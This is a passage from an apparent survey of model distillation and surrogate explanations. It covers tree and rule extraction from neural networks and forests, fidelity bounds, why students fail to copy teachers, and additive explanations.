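Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error. Even with unlimited data, the tree may differ considerably from the teacher, because it is small and the procedure picks one split at a time without looking ahead.

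They compared their method with CART, another standard tree program, trained on the teacher's labels for the original training inputs. Both methods therefore had the same teacher, but only theirs had extra inputs. The scores below measure fidelity by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of all positives that it finds. A perfect copy scores 1.

| Data set | Examples | Teacher | CART | Model extraction |
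|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Random forest | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Neural network | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Random forest | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Neural network | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Random forest | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Neural network | 0.820 | 0.842 |

The extra inputs helped every time, usually by a few points or less, and helped most on the smallest data set. The baselines did not include TREPAN, so these results do not establish whether the newer sampling method is better than the one from the 1990s.

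More samples also made the trees more repeatable. The researchers extracted ten trees from one forest and checked how often nodes in matching positions had the same feature and threshold. The average was 52 percent with 2,000 samples per node and 67 percent with 20,000, compared with 22 and 25 percent for Breiman and Shang's method. Even with the better method and 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes would differ between two runs on the same forest, which is a reason not to read much into any single split.

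Unlike Craven and Shavlik, they tested whether people could read the result. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a tree and a rule list, both copied from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. The students answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about the rule list, even though the tree had 31 nodes and the list was shorter. When asked which parts of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91 percent answered correctly with the tree and 65 percent with the rule list. Many readers lost track of the fact that a line in a rule list applies only when all the lines above it have failed.

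The diabetes tree also exposed a flaw in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. A hospital relying on the forest could withdraw preventive care from people who still needed it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern existed in both the patient records and the forest, so it was not an artifact of the tree.

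A model may still use a feature that is missing from a small tree extracted from it. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) extracted one tree from each of ten forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and changing it moved the corresponding forests' predictions by 0.49 points on average. The other three trees had no room for gender, but changing it still moved their forests' predictions by 0.25 points on average.

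### Trees of learned filters

Splits on single features work poorly for images, where one pixel means almost nothing. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node look at the whole input. Each node has a filter, a list of weights with one weight per pixel, and computes the probability of going right as

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (x·w + b)))
```

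Here *x* is the image, *w* the filter, *b* a constant, and *β* a setting that makes the choice more or less decisive. Every leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, which Frosst and Hinton call a "bigot" because its output is the same for every input. An image reaches each leaf with some probability, so the tree's output changes smoothly with the filters, and gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it does a neural network. During training, some nodes tended to send almost all images to one side and then stop learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced splits.

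The trees learned from a mixture of true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The teacher was a convolutional network for handwritten digits and an ensemble of networks for printed letters. The task for the game Connect 4 was to predict the winner from the position of the pieces.

| Task | Tree, true labels only | Tree, with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
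| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher's labels closed about half the gap between tree and network on MNIST, but only a sixth on letters. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the MNIST accuracies imply that it is between 96.0 and 97.6 percent. Whenever the tree and the network disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 4.03 percent of the test images, the sum of their error rates. They must disagree on at least 2.45 percent, the difference between their accuracies.

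It is doubtful that anyone can read such a tree, but Frosst and Hinton argue that a reader needs only the filters on the path to the chosen leaf, and can view them as images. In a tree of depth 4, one filter separates 3s from 8s by checking two areas where extra ink would close the loops of a 3, turning it into an 8. The top filter for Connect 4 reveals two types of game, those played at the edges of the board and those played in the center.

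The MNIST tree in the table, however, has depth 8 and 255 filters of 784 weights each. That is about 200,000 weights, five times as many as in the small digit network that Papamakarios trained. Explaining a single answer takes eight filters, or 6,272 weights. The pictures help only when the inputs form an image, so they don't help with the letter data, which consist of numerical measurements.

Later researchers disagree about these trees. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) counts the method among the interpretable ones, though it prefers sharper, full-color visualizations for photographs. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) rates a soft tree with only 63 internal nodes and 445 parameters as offering little or no interpretability. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement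 Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) puts the top nodes of two trees for balancing a pole side by side:

```
ordinary tree:  s3 <= -0.800
soft tree:      sigmoid(-1.14*s0 - 0.30*s1 + 0.94*s2 + 0.11*s3 + 0.99)
```

The ordinary node tests the pole's velocity, while the soft node mixes all four measurements in a way nobody can interpret without working through examples. Simplifying a soft tree after training does not reliably make it readable without hurting its performance. When the researchers reduced each node to one feature, the tree's score on this task fell from 500 to 128. A soft tree seems readable when it is shallow and its inputs are pictures, but otherwise closer to a small neural network than to an interpretable surrogate.

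### Exact copies of a forest

All the trees so far are approximations. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) builds a single tree that gives the same answer as a random forest on every possible input. This is feasible because the forest's thresholds divide the inputs into a finite number of cells, and its answer never changes within a cell. For example, if the forest's trees split income at 30 and 40 and debt at 25, all applicants fall into six rectangular cells, and the single tree only has to match the forest's answer in each one.

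The algorithm looks for the shallowest tree that does so. A region in which every cell has the same answer needs no questions. For any other region, the algorithm considers the possible dividing lines, finds the depth needed on each side, and keeps the line for which the deeper side is shallowest:

```
depth(region) = 0                                     if all cells agree
              = 1 + min over lines of max(depth(left), depth(right))   otherwise
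```

The algorithm stores the result for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. But finding the smallest tree and checking that a given tree matches the forest are both NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In the experiments, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

A single tree that reproduces a forest exactly can also be very large. A forest of nine one-question trees, each asking about a different feature, has 18 leaves. The forest predicts a class when at least five of the nine trees vote for it, and a single tree needs 252 leaves to reproduce that rule. Vidal and colleagues measured the effect on forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The table gives the average number of leaves.

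| Data set | Forest, all ten trees | Exact copy, fewest leaves | Exact copy, least depth | Least-depth copy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 39.2 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 450.9 | 21.5 |

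The smallest exact copy has fewer leaves than the forest on three data sets and three to fifteen times as many on the other three. A tree with 890 leaves is too large to read as a whole. Following one case through a copy is easier, since the shallowest copies needed at most 9.3 questions on average, while a reader of the forest might have to follow ten paths of three questions each.

Most of the extra leaves describe inputs that never occur. The forest's trees vote on every combination of features, even impossible ones such as a pregnant man, and an exact copy has to reproduce all those votes. The last column shows the trees after Vidal and colleagues remove every split that has no training example on one side. These pruned trees average 32.8 leaves, fewer than the forests, and their average accuracy on new data is 80.3 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for the forests. They still match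 the forest on every training example but are no longer guaranteed to match it on other inputs. The pruned tree therefore suits a bank that wants to replace its forest, while an auditor is better served by the unpruned copy.

These forests are tiny, and many used in practice have hundreds of deeper trees. For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that still copies the forest exactly but does not find the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20 percent more leaves on average, and it finished within a minute on a data set with more than 130,000 examples and 50 features.

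Neural networks have no such grid of thresholds, and Vidal and colleagues consider exact copies of them typically infeasible. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network in polynomial time. But the algorithm needs access to the network's internal values, and it assumes that these encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly. An analyst who can see only the network's outputs still has to approximate.

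### Evolving short rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by imitating evolution. The program starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often its answers match the network's. High-scoring sets are more likely to become parents, and the program recombines and randomly alters their rules to produce the next generation. The process runs for 200 generations.

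Each rule adds a weight to one class when all its conditions hold. The rule set totals the weights from every rule that applies to a patient and predicts the class with the largest total. A default rule covers patients to whom no other rule applies. Conditions can compare a feature with a number or with another feature, and can multiply a feature or raise it to a power. In a second experiment, NeuroRule also favors rule sets with fewer conditions. It keeps every rule set that no other beats on both size and fidelity, so it doesn't need a fixed weighting between the two.

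The teacher was a small neural network, and the tests used three medical data sets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, the researchers trained the network only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the range and held back the rest. They did this with the middle 80, 90 and 95 percent of the data. The table gives accuracy for the 90 percent version, along with size, which Kodavanti and colleagues report as the number of conditions rather than rules. The last column comes from EVOTER, the earlier system on which they built NeuroRule. EVOTER evolves rules on the true labels, without a network.

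| | Network | NeuroRule, size ignored | NeuroRule, short sets rewarded | EVOTER, short sets rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical patients | 97.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme patients | 88.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Conditions | – | 73.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Heart disease, typical patients | 88.0% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Heart disease, extreme patients | 74.4% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
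| Conditions | – | 75.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Diabetes, typical patients | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| Diabetes, extreme patients | 69.7% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Conditions | – | 101.2 | 13.9 | 7.5 |

Rewarding brevity made the rule sets far smaller with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule set that imitated the breast cancer model shrank from 73 conditions to about two and became more accurate on typical patients. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that favoring short rule sets reduces overfitting.

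They also credit the network with smoothing out errors in the labels, one of the benefits that Ba and Caruana described. The results support this only when the size of the rule set is ignored. In that case, NeuroRule beat EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons across all three data sets and all three ways of dividing them. When both systems rewarded short rule sets, EVOTER was more accurate in 10 of the 18, mostly by tiny margins. Rewarding short rule sets seems to provide much the same protection against noise as the network does. Rudin's objection to copying black boxes applies here, because an analyst who has the true labels and wants a short, accurate rule set may not need a teacher network.

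NeuroRule could still be useful for explaining a particular network, but that use depends on its fidelity, and the published tables give only accuracy. The rules' success with extreme patients counts against them as explanations. On heart disease, with the middle 95 percent used for training, the rules were right about 85.7 percent of extreme patients and the network about 71.9 percent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.8 percent of those patients.

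A third experiment covers the case in which the training data no longer exist. The researchers drew random values for each feature within its original range, had the network label the results, and evolved rules on those. These rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate on typical patients than rules evolved on real inputs. On the 90 percent version, their accuracy was 88.3 percent for breast cancer, 83.3 percent for heart disease and 70.5 percent for diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the loss to the rules copying the network's labels in regions where it had been trained on few real patients and was unreliable.

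This experiment did not reward short rule sets, so it leaves open whether NeuroRule can produce rules that are both short and accurate without the training data. It also used only as many invented patients as the original data had real ones. The network could easily have labeled many more, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

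## How much a copy loses

The accuracies of NeuroRule and its network were enough to work out a minimum rate of disagreement between them. The same reasoning applies to any teacher *t* and student *s*, with fidelity written as a probability over inputs *x* from a stated distribution *D*:

```
fidelity = P( s(x) = t(x) )     for x drawn from D
```

Inputs on which both models are right, or both wrong, do not affect the difference between their accuracies. That leaves the inputs on which only one of them is right:

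```
accuracy(t) − accuracy(s)  =  P(only t is right) − P(only s is right)
```

Whenever only one model is right, the two disagree, so neither probability on the right can exceed 1 − fidelity. It follows that

```
| accuracy(t) − accuracy(s) |  ≤  1 − fidelity
```

A copy that matches its teacher on 98 percent of a set of inputs has an accuracy within two percentage points of the teacher's on that set. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high agreement. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time can agree on only 80 percent of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

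With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so their accuracies and the fidelity determine how often each is right alone. On the promoter task, Craven and Shavlik measured 90.6 percent accuracy for the network, 87.6 percent for the TREPAN tree, and 85.7 percent fidelity, so the models disagreed on 14.3 percent of sequences. The network alone was right on 8.65 percent of sequences and the tree alone on 5.65 percent, because these shares must add up to 14.3 and differ by 3.0, the gap in accuracy.

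| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 81.95% | 8.65% |
| Network wrong | 5.65% | 3.75% |

The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of sequences, and the tree repeated only two fifths of those mistakes. An engineer who studied the tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them, and about 70 percent of the errors the engineer did find would be ones that only the tree makes.

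The other three TREPAN tasks also have two classes, so the same arithmetic works for them.

| Task | Accuracy lost | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2.7 points | 94.1% | 90% |
| Voting | 1.4 points | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein coding | 2.7 points | 92.4% | 58% |
| Promoters | 3.0 points | 85.7% | 40% |

The trees for heart disease and protein coding lost the same amount of accuracy, but one is a much better guide to its network's mistakes than the other. For this reason, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a student's retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked.

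Even a copy with high fidelity can lose the network's advantage over a simple model. If the network is three points more accurate, a copy with 97 percent fidelity could lose the entire advantage. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found this problem in regression, where the output is a number and fidelity measures how much of the variation in the network's outputs the surrogate reproduces. Some surrogates had high fidelity but failed to recover the network's gains over simpler models.

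### Agreement without copying

Accurate models agree with each other even if nobody trained one to imitate the other. On the promoter task, two unrelated models as accurate as the network and the tree would agree on about 81 percent of sequences if their errors were independent. The tree agreed with the network on 85.7 percent, which is only slightly better. On heart disease, independent errors would give 72 percent agreement, far below the 94.1 percent that TREPAN achieved.

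Errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for every model, so this baseline is probably too low. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a better one. They trained a second student in the same way from a different teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. If both students agree with that teacher equally often, the agreement comes from their being good classifiers, not from copying. In their image experiments, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

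### Three causes of low fidelity

A student may be too small, or of the wrong form, to express what the teacher computes. The transfer set may contain too few inputs or unsuitable ones. The training procedure may also fail to find a good student even when one exists.

An analyst can usually find out why a student loses fidelity by measuring it on both the transfer set and new inputs. If the student matches the teacher on the transfer set but not on new inputs, it needs more or better training inputs. If it fails on the transfer set as well, the analyst can try a larger student. If that doesn't help, the training procedure is the most likely cause.

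Stanton and colleagues examined the three causes using neural networks as both teachers and students. They first copied a small digit recognizer into a network of the same design. Given enough images, the student matched its teacher on over 99 percent of test images. They then tried a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the same design as its teacher, so it could have matched it perfectly, but agreement on test images stayed below 80 percent even after they added 50,000 generated images to the transfer set.

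A lack of capacity cannot explain this result. When the teacher was an ensemble, making the student larger also had very little effect.

Better training inputs helped slightly. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, a student trained on ordinary crops and mirror images, at a temperature of 4, agreed with the teacher on 84.5 percent of test images. Blending pairs of images, the best of the other ways of varying them, produced 86 percent agreement. Stanton and colleagues also suspected that the teacher's answers to its own training images were unrepresentative, so they trained teachers on half the data and students on the other half. Agreement rose, but only to about 85 percent at best.

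The remaining explanation was the training procedure. The students did not match their teachers even on the images they had trained on. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recolored the training images, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 60 percent of them. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79 percent after 300 passes through the data and 83.3 percent after 5,000.

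Another test showed that the student fell short because training failed to find weights that matched the teacher. The teacher's own weights would give perfect agreement, so Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of those weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5 percent, agreement jumped to almost 100 percent. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference to agreement.

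Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimization is the root cause of imperfect copying, and the evidence is strong for networks of equal size. The conclusion does not carry over directly to readable surrogates. An analyst who limits a tree to 15 questions deliberately restricts its capacity, and better optimization cannot make up for that.

Their experiments also show that a closer copy can be less accurate. When teacher and student had the same design, a larger transfer set raised fidelity but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. Fidelity and accuracy rose together when the teacher was an ensemble of three models.

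### What later work found

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) examined the mismatches one input at a time. They found that the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence in most of their image and language tasks. Where the teacher gave its chosen class a low probability, the student often gave that class an even lower one. In most of the language tasks, the student was also more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. This exaggeration occurred even when the two networks had the same architecture.

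They trace the effect to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In linear regression they could work it out exactly. If a pattern has strength *λ* and the teacher trains for time *T*, the teacher learns a fraction of the pattern. The student, training for time *t*, learns a fraction of that fraction:

```
teacher:  1 − e^(−λT)
student:  (1 − e^(−λT)) · (1 − e^(−λt))
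```

Suppose the teacher and student both train for 3 units of time. For a strong pattern with *λ* = 1, the teacher learns 95 percent and the student 90 percent. For a weak one with *λ* = 0.1, the teacher learns 26 percent and the student only 7 percent. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when the two models have learned the strong pattern equally well, the student has still learned less of the weak one.

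Weak patterns are often noise, so losing them can make the student more accurate than its teacher. This helps someone who is replacing the teacher, but it can be a problem for an auditor, because a weak pattern may also be a real quirk of the teacher that the audit should reveal.

The effect does not account for everything a student gains. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students different fractions of the teacher's training data. They also tried label smoothing, which softens the true labels evenly and involves no teacher. The table gives results on CIFAR-100.

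| Share of the data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 points | 25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

When the student trains on all the data, the teacher adds so little that mild smoothing could plausibly explain much of the gain. But a student trained on a tenth of the data must be drawing on what the teacher learned from the rest, like the speech model that Hinton and colleagues trained on soft labels. So a student can be a poor copy by Stanton and colleagues' standard and still have learned a great deal from its teacher.

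*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought small language models closer to their teachers' reasoning than ordinary fine-tuning did. But how closely a small model agreed with its teacher was only weakly related to how well it performed, and on two sets of arithmetic problems, closer agreement tended to go with worse performance.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Across 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation cut the distance between the two models' probabilities by more than half on average. Students much smaller than their teachers moved toward them the least, so capacity did matter here.

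The jet students also inherited their own teachers' mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, which the classifier should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. These shared errors are clearer evidence of copying than overall agreement, because general competence would not lead a student to repeat one teacher's errors rather than another's. On some jets, a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation made the student worse.

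### Inputs unlike those used to measure fidelity

Suppose the two-line copy from the loan example differs from the black box only on applicants with a good income but heavy debts. If they make up one applicant in a hundred, the copy's fidelity is 99 percent. If a recession raises their share to one in five, fidelity falls to 80 percent, although neither model has changed.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured such drops in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They compared the original network with a version in which they had simplified part of the internals, as researchers often do to make a network easier to interpret, rather than with a trained student.

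Friedman and colleagues first studied a network trained to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network finds the matching opening bracket using attention, which compares lists of numbers to determine which earlier symbols to use. The researchers simplified the network by compressing these lists from 32 numbers to as few as four. On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Judging the network by its simplified version would therefore have underestimated its ability.

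Another simplification, which forced the network to attend to only one earlier symbol instead of several, made the opposite error. It was faithful to the original on new arrangements, but slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Faithfulness on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore does not guarantee faithfulness on another.

The researchers repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks had trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible drop in agreement.

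Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to build it. A feature that hardly matters for familiar inputs may be essential for new ones. Including unusual inputs in that data should help with some of these failures, but this requires knowing which ones to include. Friedman and colleagues studied small networks, simplifying one component at a time, and expect that simplifying several together could make the gaps larger.

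Fidelity can also fail very close to a familiar input. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives examples of handwritten digits that a teacher and student classify alike until someone alters the image slightly.

### The same answers for different reasons

In the loan example, the black box refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40 percent of income, while the tree refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 25, regardless of income. Both refuse applicant F, who has an income of 70 and a debt of 40, but for different reasons. Under the tree's rule, F would have to cut the debt to 25 to be approved, and no increase in income would help. But the black box would approve F if the debt fell to 28 or if income rose to 100.

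*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, none of which had been trained to copy another. The researchers wanted to know whether studying an open model can explain a closed one, which users can query but not inspect.

The experiment used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. Each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", were recorded for every question. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, so it runs from 0 to 1. Sentences were then deleted one at a time, and the change in log-odds was recorded. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes, and it is high when the same sentences affect both models' log-odds.

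| Median over pairs of models | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |

When the researchers repeated the sentence test on the same model, the results correlated at 0.913 or higher, so measurement noise does not explain the gap.

Part of the gap, however, arises because two models that get most questions right will both have high log-odds when the true answer is yes and low ones when it is no. This alone makes their outputs correlate, which raises prediction fidelity. Among questions with the same true answer, the difference nearly disappears, at 0.498 against 0.428 for "yes" and 0.407 against 0.429 for "no". Among questions that both models answered correctly, it reverses, to about 0.2 for prediction and over 0.5 for attribution. The result is therefore better read as a warning that agreement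 on answers pooled across all questions overstates how alike two models are than as a general law that models share answers but not reasons.

Similar internals were no better as evidence. The models' attention patterns had a median similarity of 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost nothing about which sentences influenced another's output.

The open model Qwen 2.5-14B was better at identifying which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o when the evidence was clear. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, it identified the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for choosing by word overlap and 29 percent for chance. On the remaining questions, it was right only 47 percent of the time. The method needs output probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues could not test the Claude or GPT-5 models, which do not provide them.

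DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, warns that a readable surrogate can match a black box's performance without relying on the same reasoning. It recommends computing which features most affect each model's predictions on the same inputs and measuring how much the two lists overlap.

### A separate fidelity figure for every leaf

A single average also doesn't show where a surrogate is reliable. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, attach a fidelity estimate to each leaf of a tree copied from a neural network. The obvious estimate, the share of the leaf's training inputs for which the network gives the same answer as the leaf, is too optimistic because the tree's questions were chosen to make that share high. Over 25 data sets, it overstated fidelity by an average of six percentage points. On one set of sonar readings, where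 the tree matched the network on 71.5 percent of test cases, it overstated fidelity by 19 points.

Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with calibration inputs that neither the network nor the tree saw in training. Suppose 40 of these reach a leaf, and the network agrees with the leaf on 38. The network's answer for a new applicant at the leaf is unknown, so the method calculates the share of agreements for both possible answers. The share is 38 out of 41, or 0.93, if the network disagrees and 39 out of 41, or 0.95, if it agrees. The leaf's fidelity estimate is the interval between these values. With only four calibration inputs and three agreements, the interval would be wider, from 0.6 to 0.8, because there is less evidence. The full method, called Venn-Abers, also pools leaves with similar estimates.

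They demonstrated it on a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. Two of the extracted rules were:

```
LogP <= 1.2                                    → no inhibition   [0.961, 1.0]
LogP > 2.5 and 0.47 < FractionCSP3 <= 0.56     → indecisive      [0.451, 0.656]
```

LogP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and FractionCSP3 is the share of its carbon atoms with a certain type of bonding. A chemist can use the top rule as a description of the network and ignore the bottom one.

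Calibration removed nearly all of the overstatement. On each of the 25 data sets, the tree's actual fidelity fell within the average interval. Calibration did not make the trees more faithful. Their average fidelity was 88.2 percent with it and 88.3 percent without. It also required holding back a third of the training data. An analyst who already has a trained teacher could give up less, because calibrating fidelity requires new inputs but no true labels.

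This is only a partial remedy. The intervals are valid only for inputs that resemble the calibration data, so a leaf marked 0.96 may be much less faithful after a recession or on a new family of molecules. They also measure how well the copy's answers match the original model's, not whether it reaches them in the same way.

### When distilling is easier than learning

Boix-Adserà's *Towards a theory of model distillation* studies how much data and computing time a good copy requires in principle. It calls a class of teachers distillable into a class of students if an algorithm can, with high probability, find a student whose fidelity is at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution of inputs. The definition resembles the standard one for learning from data, except that the algorithm receives the whole teacher instead of only labeled examples, so it can query the teacher freely or read its weights.

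Distilling a rule from a trained network can take far fewer steps than learning it from data. Suppose an answer depends on only 3 of 100 yes-or-no inputs, and nobody knows which. Researchers believe that learning such a rule from noisy examples takes time proportional to at least 100³, or a million steps, because no method does much better than trying every set of three. But if a trained network has already learned the rule, an analyst can change its inputs and see whether the answer changes. By changing many inputs at once and repeatedly halving the group, the analyst can find a relevant input in about seven queries. Once all three are known, eight more queries give the network's answer to every combination of them. Boix-Adserà calls this strategy "learn first, distill later".

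A similar result covers the amount of data needed. If every teacher in the class can be matched arbitrarily closely by some student, the number of sample inputs needed grows only as log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the acceptable rate of disagreement with the teacher and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 99 percent fidelity with a 5 percent chance of failure, that is around 300 inputs, up to a constant factor. A student that disagreed with the teacher on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass 300 random checks only about one time in twenty. Surprisingly, the number does not grow with the variety of possible students, unlike in ordinary learning. The theorem does not give a fast way to find the student, though.

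Both results assume that a simple copy exists, but an analyst who wants a short tree usually has to settle for the best approximation. In some of these cases, no finite number of samples guarantees a student close to the best one. Even when a small tree computes exactly what the network does, finding that tree from the network's answers to queries is NP-hard.

Boix-Adserà's own tree algorithm avoids this obstacle by reading the network's internal values. It starts with single conditions and checks whether a weighted sum of the internal values can reproduce each one. It extends only the conditions that pass, for example from "A" to "A and not B", then assembles the best tree from those it has kept. The tests used networks trained on data that random trees had labeled, with 100 inputs and up to five levels of questions. At the largest setting, the algorithm recovered four of the five deepest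 trees perfectly and matched the fifth on 97 percent of inputs, after checking about 0.02 percent of the possible conditions. These networks had learned from trees, however, and Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to have useful simple copies. Tests on real data are left to later work.

### Training the network to be easier to copy

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary training optimizes a network for accuracy alone, so the network may learn boundaries between classes that no short decision tree can match. A short tree copied from such a network will oversimplify it, however good the copying method.

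TREPAN's small heart-disease tree suggests this is not always true, but ordinary training does not ensure such a result, and it did not happen on the promoter task.

Wu and colleagues' answer is to make simplicity part of the training. Networks trained on the same data often reach similar accuracy in different ways, and some of those ways may be easier to describe. They therefore add a penalty to the usual loss:

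```
total loss = prediction error + λ · (steps needed to follow the network as a tree)
```

A large *λ* pushes the network toward decisions that a small tree can reproduce. Gradient descent uses the slope of the penalty, which is how much the penalty changes when the weights change slightly. A tree-fitting program doesn't provide that slope, so Wu and colleagues had to construct a smooth approximation of the penalty.

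"Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability" trains neural networks with a penalty that favors networks a small decision tree can imitate. It tests the method on speech recognition and on treatment data for patients with sepsis and HIV. At low complexity, the penalized networks were more accurate than networks trained with the usual penalties on large weights, and noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data.

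If the tree that explains such a network is no more accurate than a directly trained tree, the fidelity bound implies that it disagrees with the network on a share of inputs at least as large as the accuracy gap between the network and the directly trained tree. The penalty can make disagreements rarer, but the network can be more accurate than its own tree only if the two sometimes disagree.

For some tasks, a penalty strong enough to produce a small tree makes the network much less accurate. For these, Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions that people already recognize, such as categories of intensive-care patients, and penalize complexity separately in each region. The network can follow different rules for each category, and a doctor reads only the tree for the patient's category. Both penalties require control over training, so they can help a hospital that builds its own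 model but not an auditor who receives a finished one.

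## Additive models written out as curves and code

A small decision tree poorly approximates a model whose output changes gradually. If a lender's black box raises the score a little for every extra thousand dollars of income, a tree needs a new threshold for each step and has to repeat the thresholds in every branch where they apply. An additive model needs only one curve for income, and it adds that curve's value to the values from the curves for debt, age and the other inputs.

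### Fitting curves to a black box

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, train additive students to explain neural networks. The student has the form

```
student(x) = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + ... + hp(xp)
```

Here *h0* is a constant and every other *h* is the shape function of one feature. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's. For classifiers, that output is the logit, as Ba and Caruana recommended. The transfer set is the training data with the labels removed, and the teacher labels each input once.

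They tried two kinds of shape function. One is a spline, a smooth curve that joins cubic pieces. The other is a sum of small decision trees that all use the same feature. To build the sums, the program cycles through the features, fitting a small tree on each one to the student's remaining error and adding it to that feature's function. Trees and splines gave nearly the same results. Trees followed sudden jumps better but were more jagged where there was little data.

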